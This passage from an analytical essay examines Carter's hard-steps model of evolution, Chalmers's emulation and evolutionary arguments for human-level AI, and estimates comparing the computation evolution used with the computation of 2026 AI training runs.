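| 2 | 1.83 billion | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.38 billion | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.10 billion | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.69 billion | 0.21 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.26 billion | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

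Shulman and Bostrom give Carter's limit as three hard steps, but he wrote in 1983 that there was at least one and probably not more than two. Three was the lowest number he found difficult to reconcile with the Sun's remaining lifetime, and in 2007 he again described his original estimate as one or two. The difference matters little because there is no sharp boundary. On the halfway figure, a quarter of successful planets with two hard steps would finish as early as Earth did, as would an eighth of those with three.

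Such a low limit surprised Carter. The fossil record had given him the impression of steady progress through many improbable changes, and he would have guessed that dozens of them were hard steps. He saw two ways to explain the conflict. Some change in climate might make the Earth uninhabitable long before the Sun burned out, which would allow more hard steps. Or most of the apparently important changes might have been unnecessary. Placental mammals produced a civilization, for example, but he saw no obvious reason why egg-laying animals couldn't have done so.

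In 1983 Carter was inclined to think that many of these changes were unnecessary. He suggested that the hard steps might have been the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development." Later climate research supported the earlier deadline. By 2007 he accepted that the Earth might remain habitable for only about another billion years, and he raised his estimate to between four and eight hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) report model estimates that the biosphere, or at least its land plants, will last another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years.

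An average remainder of 1.1 billion years corresponds to exactly four hard steps, but one observed remainder is weak evidence for any particular number. In the model, the probability of finishing n steps at about the 80% mark is proportional to n × 0.8^n, which is highest for four and five steps equally. By Bayes' rule, the date shifts the odds in favor of four steps over one by a factor of only about 2, and over seven by about 1.1. It is stronger evidence against large numbers of steps, shifting the odds in favor of four over twenty by a factor of about 7, and over a hundred by about 80 million.

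That matters for AI because it rules out one way intelligence could have been hard to evolve. If evolution had needed extraordinary luck at every stage, with hundreds of hard steps, we would expect humans to have appeared extremely close to the end of the Earth's habitable period. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that ordinary evolution must have been enough, between a few hard steps, to produce something like the progress seen in the fossil record.

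The model also makes it unlikely that several hard steps happened recently. Suppose there were seven hard steps, the last being the appearance of human intelligence. The other six would be scattered over the previous 4.4 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is 6 × 6 million / 4.4 billion, or about 0.8%. Hanson said the model strongly suggests at most one hard step in the past hundred million years. By the same calculation, the chance of a second is about 13%, so his claim is probably true but less certain.

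There could still have been one recent hard step, and it could have been arbitrarily improbable. Carter's "final breakthrough" in the brain would be such a step. We can't tell from the model whether this step would also be hard for engineers or, like the wheel, is hard only for evolution.

### What the model assumes

Hanson's calculation applies to steps that work like his locks, where failure today leaves the chance of success tomorrow about the same. Some events may have offered only one chance, such as a planet forming at a suitable distance from its star. Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?* distinguishes four kinds of step. In a "try-try" step, evolution searches at a constant rate until it succeeds, as Hanson's calculation assumes. In a "try-once" step, life settles permanently into one state, which may or may not be the right one. The other two kinds are a delay of roughly fixed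 length and a wait for some outside condition to change.

For AI, the biggest gap in the model is try-once steps, which can be extremely improbable without affecting when intelligence appears. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but only one design in a trillion could develop into a human-level brain, and the first design to appear would fill the available niches and keep out the rest. Intelligence would then be very rare, but where it did evolve, it would appear on the same schedule as if every design had worked. The limit of a few hard steps doesn't apply to try-once steps.

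Fixed delays strengthen the limit. Suppose that a slow process, which takes the same time on every planet, used 2 billion of the 4.4 billion years. The hard steps then took 2.4 billion of the 3.5 billion years available to them. The share of successful planets that finish this early falls from 0.51 to 0.32 if there are three hard steps, and from 0.21 to 0.07 if there are seven.

The model also treats steps as permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out every organism that carries an important innovation. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to catastrophes that undo a step. Successful planets would then tend to be those that went on to the later steps before a catastrophe struck. This shortens the gaps between steps, so there could be more hard steps than Carter's formula suggests. Shulman and Bostrom think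 the correction is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer period also gives the later steps more time to happen.

Requiring the steps to occur in a fixed order matters less. It lowers the overall chance of success by a factor of n!, but that factor cancels along with the rates. Carter points out that the t^n rule also holds if some steps are harder than others.

The length of the habitable period is a harder problem because it varies from planet to planet. According to Shulman and Bostrom, a star with 90% of the Sun's mass lasts about 30% longer, and lighter stars are more common. If their planets stay habitable for proportionally longer and intelligence requires six hard steps, a planet around such a star would have 1.3^6, or nearly five, times the Earth's chance of producing it. For a star that lasts ten times as long as the Sun, the factor would be a million. Most observers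 should then live around small, long-lived stars, but we live around the Sun. In a related discussion, Sandora (2019) suggests in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* that stars much lighter than the Sun may be unable to support complex life. If so, the puzzle mostly disappears; otherwise, our living near a star like the Sun is evidence against a large number of hard steps.

Carter assumed that the timing of evolution is independent of the Sun's lifetime, and that nothing would have delayed us if intelligence were easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues dispute both assumptions. They propose that early conditions on Earth, such as a lack of oxygen, caused the delay by making complex life impossible, and that there may have been no hard steps at all.

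## Chalmers's two deductive arguments, 2010

Carter's reasoning challenges one step of the evolutionary argument, and other critics have challenged other steps of both arguments. Chalmers wrote the steps out as numbered premises so that anyone who rejected a conclusion would have to say which premise they denied. Both of his arguments are deductive, so if all the premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

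Chalmers had presented the case in a talk in 2009. One member of the audience complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that he consistently refused to define AI. The 2010 paper defines it by the standard of an average human. It also qualifies each conclusion with "before long," meaning within centuries, and "absent defeaters," meaning that nothing stops people from using whatever ability they have to create intelligent systems. Defeaters include disasters, bans and a general lack of interest in AI.

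In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a symposium of 26 commentaries on the paper. By Chalmers's count, about fifteen were sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion, three were mildly skeptical and about seven rejected it. Awret (2012), the guest editor, listed in *Introduction* which premises several of the critics attacked.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz predicted that there would be a defeater. He argued that if an intelligence explosion is likely, it has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings are probably running us as a simulation. He thought they would probably destroy us before we could build anything that threatened them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations unattended and look only at the statistics, so they would have little to fear from ours. Prinz also suggested that disease, environmental destruction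 or weapons might wipe us out first. Chalmers granted this, since his conclusion applies only if no such disaster occurs. That reply is fair, but it means we can't use his arguments to work out how likely human-level AI is to arrive without also estimating the chance of a disaster or a ban.

Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents AI, because that would make his conclusion almost trivially true. The hardest case to classify is a shortage of resources. For example, engineers might know exactly how to copy a brain but need more computers than the world could ever build. In 2010 he said that such a shortage might count either as a defeater or as a sign that people lack the ability. In 2012 he listed it as a defeater. On that reading, his conclusion could be true even if nobody ever has the resources to build human-level AI.

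### The emulation argument

The emulation argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that every organ in the body, including the brain, seems to consist of parts that interact according to laws. He supports the second by arguing that computers can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. The third premise follows mostly from his definitions, because an emulation approximately reproduces patterns of human behavior, and he counts a system that behaves like a human as human-level AI.

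Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection to the argument is a strong form of dualism, the view that the mind has a nonphysical part that affects the brain. If this view is right, some neurons fire when physical laws alone would not make them fire, and a copy of the physical brain would leave something out. Chalmers is himself a dualist about consciousness, which he regards as something over and above physical processes. But he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical affects neurons in a way that engineers couldn't reproduce. He adds that the question isn't entirely settled, given how little anyone knows about the brain and consciousness.

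Three of the 2012 commentators worried that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield named understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn a culture. Awret reads Greenfield as denying both that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it, and thinks Heylighen seems to do the same. Chalmers answered that his argument doesn't assume that intelligence is only information processing. If a brain needs a body and a society to think well, the job is larger but still possible, because engineers can simulate those too or put the emulation in a robot that lives among other intelligent beings.

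### Gödel's theorem and thought without rules

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that no machine can match the human mind. The theorem applies to any computer program M that proves statements of arithmetic and never proves a false one. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G(M), that amounts to "M can't prove this statement." If M proved G(M), then G(M) would be false, but M never proves a false statement. So M can't prove G(M), which means that G(M) is true.

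In the version of Lucas's argument in Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), a person can follow this reasoning and recognize that G(M) is true, but a mind equivalent to M could not. The same applies to every other program, so the mind is not a program. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed Lucas's argument.

The weak point is the assumption that M never proves anything false. Someone might be able to check this for a simple program. But a program that captured all of a person's mathematical ability would be enormous and might make the same mistakes people make, so the person couldn't tell just by thinking whether it was free of error. They could still show that if M never contradicts itself, then G(M) is true, but a program strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove that if-then statement too.

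Chalmers thinks that all arguments of this kind fail. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of one side of a planned debate with the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, argues more generally that only a mathematical argument could prove that some part of human thought is beyond computers, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. By contrast, mathematicians do accept the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). The lack of an accepted proof leaves it possible that human thought is computable, but doesn't establish that it is.

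Bringsjord claimed in the symposium that people can do things that no ordinary computer could do, even with unlimited time and memory. He thought AI couldn't do these things either, so it would never reach the human level. Chalmers replied that Bringsjord had given no argument there for his claim about people. If the claim is true, and people are part of nature, then nature contains processes that ordinary computers can't reproduce, and engineers may be able to build machines that use them.

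Chalmers had answered Penrose in the same way in 2010. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that it is a mechanical system, so engineers might build a device that exploits the same processes. With this reply, Chalmers can still conclude that people can build human-level AI, but not that they can do it by copying a brain in software. He also loses one of his two reasons for the second premise, because if Penrose is right, a computer could not simulate the brain's physical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers would then need another reason to expect engineers to master those processes within centuries.

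The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human thought doesn't work by applying rules to symbols, as the AI programs of the time did. Chalmers replies that the brain could still be a machine that works at a lower level than symbols. An emulation needs rules for how each neuron responds to its signals, but no rules for recognizing a face or choosing a chess move. Artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple linked units, also work without such rules and run on ordinary computers. Dreyfus's objection is therefore a problem for attempts to write out the rules of thought, but not for brain emulation.

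### Is "within centuries" realistic?

Simulating a brain atom by atom would take far more computing power than exists. A human brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms, and molecular simulations advance in steps of about 10^−15 seconds. Even with one operation per atom per step, far fewer than a real simulation would need, running the brain at natural speed would take 10^26 × 10^15 = 10^41 FLOP/s, about the combined output of 10^26 modern AI chips. The second premise therefore depends on scale separation, which means being able to ignore most of this detail without changing how the simulated brain behaves.

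The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky argued in the symposium that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon, and that an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers replied that emulation doesn't need an exact copy. Background noise already makes a brain's activity vary, so a model that stays roughly within that range would do something the person might have done in the same situation. Turing had made much the same point about analog calculating machines.

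Greenfield objected that neurons are not fixed components, because they constantly adapt to new situations. Chalmers agreed that an emulation would have to include the chemistry behind this adaptation, but he thought this only required more detail and saw no obstacle in principle.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought that designing a machine more intelligent than people would require complete knowledge of our own psychology, and that existing AI showed the goal was far off. Chalmers answered that engineers could copy a brain by brute force and study the copy afterwards. He also said that the state of AI in 2012 might count against human-level AI within years, or perhaps decades, but had little bearing on whether it would arrive within centuries.

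Chalmers also offered a rough timetable. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 scientists would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and the way those connections change. He allowed another century for whatever else mattered inside neurons and in the brain's overall organization, and a third for the body and its surroundings. This would put a complete emulation at about 2300. He called these figures seat-of-the-pants estimates and meant them to be conservative. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested that emulation might be possible within decades, which he doubted. (Attempts to emulate the brains of small animals have since provided better evidence than either guess.)

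Chalmers's forecast for human-level AI by any method was more optimistic. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on computer speed because he thought that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He suspected that most neuroscientists would find the forecasts based on brain emulation too optimistic.

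None of these dates follows from Chalmers's premises. He was judging from the history of AI research, in which pioneers of one method after another had made predictions that failed, though many of those predictions had not been obviously unreasonable. He quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "A year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God."

### Behavior without a mind

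Some critics accept that engineers could copy a brain but deny that the copy would be intelligent. In 1980, Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. People outside receive sensible replies, but the person inside understands none of the conversation. Searle thought that a computer simulating a Chinese speaker's brain would understand no more Chinese than that person does.

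In 1981 Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could type in a conversation of limited length. It could pass for a person just by looking up the replies. Block's machine reproduces only a person's outputs, so it is not an objection to brain emulation in particular, but Searle's objection does apply to emulations.

Chalmers avoids both objections by defining intelligence in terms of behavior, including how a system would act in situations that never arise. He argues that systems that acted as if they were superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. Dennett objected in the symposium that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centered on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

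One drawback of defining intelligence this way is that if someone could build Block's machine and make its conversations long enough, it would be as intelligent in conversation as a person, though it only looks things up. The third premise also becomes nearly true by definition, so the argument depends more on the second. A model that sounded like a person but failed on unfamiliar problems would not be an emulation in Chalmers's sense, so building one wouldn't show that people can emulate brains. The conclusion also leaves open whether the AI would be conscious, which matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to survive as a computer copy of their own brain.

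Chalmers uses a separate argument to address whether a computer copy of a brain would be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. The person behaves the same throughout and keeps insisting that they are conscious. It seems very unlikely that replacing any single neuron would make their consciousness vanish. If it faded gradually instead, the person would at some point have only a dim remnant of their experience and not notice that anything was wrong. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that consciousness stays, in which case a complete computer copy would be conscious too.

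Searle's supporters could accept that consciousness fades without the person noticing. Chalmers concedes that this would be strange but logically possible. The argument also assumes that a device can reproduce everything a neuron does, which Penrose would deny of an ordinary computer. But one can decide whether people can build human-level AI, as Chalmers defines it, without settling the matter.

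### Why emulation may stop at the human level

Chalmers's step from human-level AI to more intelligent AI relies on an extendible method, his term for a method that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning seems extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Artificial evolution seems extendible for similar reasons. Having children is the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, but it is not an extendible method.

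Brain emulation may not be extendible either. Once an emulation behaves like the original brain, making it more accurate brings it closer to that brain but doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so running the emulation faster doesn't count as making it more intelligent. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, but he would still rate it as human-level.

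Emulations could still help people reach the next stage. Researchers could experiment on them, alter them to make them more intelligent, or put large teams of them to work on AI. Chalmers later said that speed and numbers alone might produce something close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

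### The evolutionary argument and luck

The evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did this, then people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Almost every biologist accepts the first premise, so most of the debate is about the second. Chalmers supports it by contrasting blind evolution with intelligent engineers. He then lists advantages that evolution might have relied on and that engineers lack: help from a superintelligent being or some other nonmechanical process, a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

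To show more clearly what such critics have to deny, Chalmers changes "evolution produced human-level intelligence" to "evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and nonmiraculously" in both premises. This makes the second premise more plausible, because engineers are more likely to match a process that worked by ordinary means and without extraordinary luck. But anyone who thinks evolution needed divine help or extraordinary luck will now reject the first premise.

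This change doesn't make the conclusion any more probable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that evolution needed extraordinary luck, and gives engineers a 90% chance of success if it didn't and a 30% chance if it did. The overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. In the original version, the first premise is certain and the second has a probability of 66%. In the revised version, the first premise has a probability of 60%, and the step from there to AI has a probability of 90%. The total is still 66%, but the revised argument supports only 54 of those percentage points. The other 12 come from cases in which evolution needed extraordinary luck and engineers succeed anyway.

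The two added words also need different kinds of evidence. Biology supports "mechanically," because mutation and selection are ordinary physical processes. But such processes can include a step so improbable that it happens on one planet in a trillion, so biology's success in explaining evolution doesn't establish "nonmiraculously." If Carter is right, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't establish it either. Chalmers calls the revised premise plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much luck was involved.

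Shulman and Bostrom raised Carter's objection in the symposium, and Chalmers accepted that it calls into question the inference from evolution to AI. He was fairly sympathetic to the Self-Indication Assumption, which favors the view that intelligence evolves easily. He also agreed that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses is some evidence for that view.

Chalmers gave the emulation argument the main role and the evolutionary argument a secondary one. The emulation argument works even if human brains were the result of a one-in-a-trillion accident, since there are now billions of them to copy. But he thought emulation was the method least likely to lead beyond the human level. For the later stages of the intelligence explosion, he relied on his view that if human-level AI is possible at all, people should also be able to produce it through learning or artificial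 evolution.

A remaining objection to the second premise is that evolution, even if it was mechanical and involved no miracle, may have had a history too complex to duplicate. Plotnitsky argued that if artificial evolution needed that much complexity, it might be impossible within the time Chalmers allowed. Chalmers replied that engineers don't have to repeat the history of life, only to run a process similar enough to produce intelligence, perhaps by a very different route. He had no decisive argument that they could do this within centuries, but said he would be surprised if they couldn't, given what artificial evolution had achieved in its first few decades. His premise leaves open whether engineers would rerun evolution on computers or design an intelligent system themselves. Shulman and Bostrom treat these as two separate versions of the argument because rerunning evolution could take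 vastly more computation.

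## How much computation evolution used, 2012–2026

In the first of their two versions, which Shulman and Bostrom call the argument from problem difficulty, engineers may use any method they like:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
3. If human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
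4. If human-level AI is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably build it before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will build human-level AI before long.

"Non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so intelligence develops on most planets with life. Shulman and Bostrom contrast this with a scenario in which intelligence develops on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

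Their argument from evolutionary algorithms concerns programs that keep a population of candidate designs, score them, and make altered copies of the best ones. It keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces the rest with the claim that computers will before long be fast enough to repeat all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past within a time people are willing to wait. The conclusion is that running evolutionary algorithms on those computers should produce human-level AI.

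The argument from problem difficulty depends mostly on premise 3 and, as with aviation, the evidence for that premise has to come from outside evolution. Shulman and Bostrom add that too much optimism about engineers would make the argument pointless. Someone who expects AI researchers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution does not need to ask how difficult intelligence was to evolve.

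The argument from evolutionary algorithms assumes less about engineers' ability, because the computer does the searching. It depends on the claim about hardware, which anyone can check with arithmetic. Both arguments also depend on premise 2, which Carter's reasoning calls into question. Shulman and Bostrom grant that premise for their estimate, so they count only the evolution that happened on Earth.

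### Counting neurons

Scoring the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and a brain has to develop and learn before a program can score it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count the neurons a computer would have to simulate, not the animals.

They also leave out all evolution before nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. Engineers can run computers on electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. This excludes nearly all organisms, since about 5×10^30 bacteria and other simple single-celled organisms are alive today, compared with 10^19 insects.

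The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Give each of the 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5. That makes 10^24 neurons. This is probably too many, since most small insects may have only a few thousand, although a honeybee has almost a million.
2. Multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Humans hardly affect the total. Before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or under 10^18 neurons altogether.
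3. Replay a billion years in one year. The simulation has to run 10^9 times faster than life, so it does as much work as 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 neurons running at natural speed.
4. Multiply by the cost of simulating one neuron for one second, which depends on the level of detail.

The results of the fourth step are below. The last column multiplies each rate by the 3×10^7 seconds in a year.

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to replay evolution in a year | Total FLOP |
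|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3×10^41 to 3×10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3×10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 1.2×10^6 | 10^40 | 4×10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4×10^50 to 4×10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Their inputs give the upper end, but the models they mention that need the least computation give a lower end of 10^34, a thousand times higher than the reported figure. To get 10^31 with 10^25 neurons, each neuron could perform only one operation every 17 minutes of its life. They mention nothing that would explain the difference, so it looks like a mistake.

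The slip affects their claim that even a century of continued Moore's law, the long trend of steadily cheaper computing, would not close the gap. If computing improves tenfold every 6.7 years, a century takes computers from the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s to 10^31 FLOP/s, which is exactly the lower end they reported. The corrected figure of 10^34 FLOP/s is a thousand times higher, so it supports their claim better than their own figure does.

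The total is more useful than the rate for comparisons with AI training because it doesn't depend on the deadline. Shulman and Bostrom's printed range corresponds to totals of 3×10^38 to 3×10^51 FLOP. The correction raises the lower end to 3×10^41 FLOP.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a draft report on when people would build "transformative AI," meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not quite the same as human-level AI. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when a project could afford it. She based the first estimate on several comparisons to biology, which she called biological anchors. The most demanding, the evolution anchor, assumes that engineers' methods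 are only about as efficient as natural selection, so training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her inputs:

- **Time.** Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10^16 seconds.
- **Population.** Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of tiny worms, are alive at any moment. Cotra takes 10^21 as the average population of our ancestors.
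- **Computation per animal.** She credits each nematode with 10^4 FLOP/s.

Together the worms perform 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s, and over the whole period this comes to 10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

Including animals larger than nematodes would change the total little. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, today's 7 billion people perform 7×10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes, and for most of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none at all.

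Cotra's total is about 3,000 times lower than the one Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give for very simple neurons. The difference has three sources. Cotra's 10^21 nematodes would have about 3×10^23 neurons, based on the 302 in the best-studied species, which is around 30 times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom counted. She allowed 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, or about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, which is 30 times less than they did. She also used about a third as much time. Nobody can settle these three judgments precisely, so an error of a few orders of magnitude in either estimate would not be surprising.

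Cotra used the evolution anchor in her forecast mainly as a generous upper limit. She gave it a weight of only 10%, according to Epoch AI's summary. She put 65% on three estimates based on the brain's processing speed and how neural networks improve with more data. Those estimates center on 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP.

### The gap in 2026

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 used about 5×10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The evolution anchor is 2×10^14 times larger. Companies don't always publish such figures, and Epoch AI searches recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads, so it could easily miss a larger run behind an unreleased model. But a model trained with a hundred times as much computation as Grok 4 would still leave a gap of 12 orders of magnitude.

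Data centers give another way to measure the gap. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's main 2023 model, 23 times a month. Lee expected another site, Colossus 2, to more than double this by the end of 2026. In November, Colossus 2 was the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train, so a site with twice Atlanta's capacity could do about 10^27 FLOP a month and would need about 8 trillion years to reach 10^41 FLOP.

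Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, training runs would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years. Part of this growth comes from higher spending, though, and no company can keep multiplying its budget for two decades. Cotra assumed that spending on a single run would stop growing at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. If only the price of computing changed, falling at the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, reaching 10^41 FLOP would take about 95 years.

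The hardware claim in the argument from evolutionary algorithms is therefore false for now if it means repeating everything evolution did. Its defenders have to show that engineers could skip most of that computation.

### What evolution wasted

Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Parasites evolve new ways to infect their hosts and hosts evolve new defenses, and a great deal of selection goes into this without making either smarter. Even where intelligence is useful, selection may not favor it, because a better brain uses more energy and often takes longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, most animals die before they can benefit from what they learn.

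Survival is also a poor test of intelligence. A flood kills clever and stupid animals alike, and an animal's life yields only one noisy result, the number of its offspring. Engineers can test problem solving directly. Shulman and Bostrom think a good test could measure an animal's competence with far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime. Engineers could also arrange tests in order of difficulty so that each small improvement earns a reward, and change the procedure if the population gets stuck on a mediocre design.

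Evolution keeps producing mutations that have reliably killed their carriers for millions of years. Similar mutations tend to have similar effects, but evolution can't use that to avoid likely failures, whereas a person who saw ten related changes fail would try something else.

These savings multiply, so three thousandfold savings would remove nine orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, the total could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, saving 5 orders of magnitude would leave 10^36 FLOP, far more than any training run has used. Saving 10 would leave 10^31 FLOP, about 20,000 times the size of Grok 4's run. Saving 25 would leave 10^16 FLOP, which the fastest computer of 2012 could do in one second.

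That last result suggests that writing a reasonable evolutionary algorithm isn't enough to save 25 orders of magnitude. Researchers have run such algorithms for decades with far more computation than this, and none has produced human-level AI. They may have lacked the right tests or the right kind of program to evolve, but then the hard part is finding those, and faster computers don't solve it. The uncertainty about the savings is larger than the whole gap between the computation evolution used and what present computers can do, so the estimate can't show whether the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeeds. For this reason, Shulman and Bostrom fall back on the argument from problem difficulty.

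### Bodies and environments

Sempere objects that the evolution anchor is too low because it counts only the computation done by brains. Neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating a world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo likewise had to keep track of the board as well as its own calculations. Sempere found the anchor persuasive because he thinks that as much computation as evolution used would probably produce human-level intelligence. He doesn't know how large the underestimate is, but thinks it could be many orders of magnitude.

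How much computation a simulated world adds depends on its detail. Sempere mentions Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks, which needs a computer that runs at about 5×10^11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) review the criticisms in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and calculate that running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would add about 5×10^27 FLOP. The hardware used for one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere would add 4×10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP.

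However, one copy of Minecraft is a very small world for 10^21 worms. If engineers used as much computation for the environment as for the brains, 10^25 FLOP/s, the total would only double. The Earth's surface is 5×10^14 square meters, so each square meter would get 2×10^10 FLOP/s, and every 25 square meters would get as much as a computer that runs Minecraft. That seems generous for an animal the size of a dog. But if every nematode needed its own Minecraft, the environment would take 5×10^32 FLOP/s and the total would rise to about 5×10^48 FLOP. The objection could therefore matter very little or add more than seven orders of magnitude, depending on how much detail a worm's surroundings need.

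Cotra had considered the computation needed to simulate an environment and left it out of her estimate. She thought that a model trained on text or images needs almost no simulated environment, and that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves. But people designed those games to run on little computation, so they aren't evidence that a world rich enough to evolve intelligence would also need little.

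Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would resemble nature. An artificial one could reward abstract reasoning without also rewarding fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They also consider putting the evolving programs into robots, which would give them a perfectly realistic environment without the need to simulate one. But robots can't run faster than real time, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

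Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, then gave up. They noticed that the attempt defeated the purpose of the anchor, which was meant to rely on what evolution actually did. An estimate based on a hypothetical world that needs less computation depends on speculation about what evolution could have done without.

Some critics have tried to avoid such speculation by counting every atom. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a calculation by a blogger called Meandering Moose, who allows one FLOP per second for each atom. With 10^10 people, 10^28 atoms in each, a factor of 10^6 for all other life and the environment, and 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP. This is far too low for a molecular simulation, which would take 10^75 FLOP at one operation per atom for each 10^−15-second step. But nobody has given a good reason to think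 that evolving intelligence requires tracking atoms.

The researcher Ege Erdil started from sunlight. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, gives the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At 3 degrees above absolute zero this is about 3×10^−23 joules. The Earth receives about 4×10^24 joules a year from the Sun, enough in theory to erase 10^47 bits. Erdil then made four reductions:

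- 2 to 3 orders of magnitude because each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- 4 to 5 because real physical systems are much less efficient than the theoretical limit
- 2 to 3 because most of the energy did nothing for evolution
- 2 because the Earth is a hundred times warmer than 3 degrees

The result was about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The total would range from 10^43 FLOP with the largest reductions to 10^46 with the smallest. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human brain, which gave 6×10^40 FLOP, or of a whole human body, which gave 2×10^40. These figures are close to Cotra's.

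An energy budget can set an upper limit on how much computation happened on Earth, but not on how much a simulation would need. Ahuja and Schmidt note that a computer may use more energy to simulate a process than the process uses. For example, a supercomputer uses megawatts of power to simulate a few molecules that move on their own at room temperature. The sunlight estimates therefore test Cotra's neuron count better than they test Sempere's objection.

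All these figures also assume that simulating evolution on one planet would be enough to produce intelligence. If most planets like the Earth never evolve it, engineers might have to rerun evolution many times, which Erdil thought could add as many as six orders of magnitude to the computation needed.

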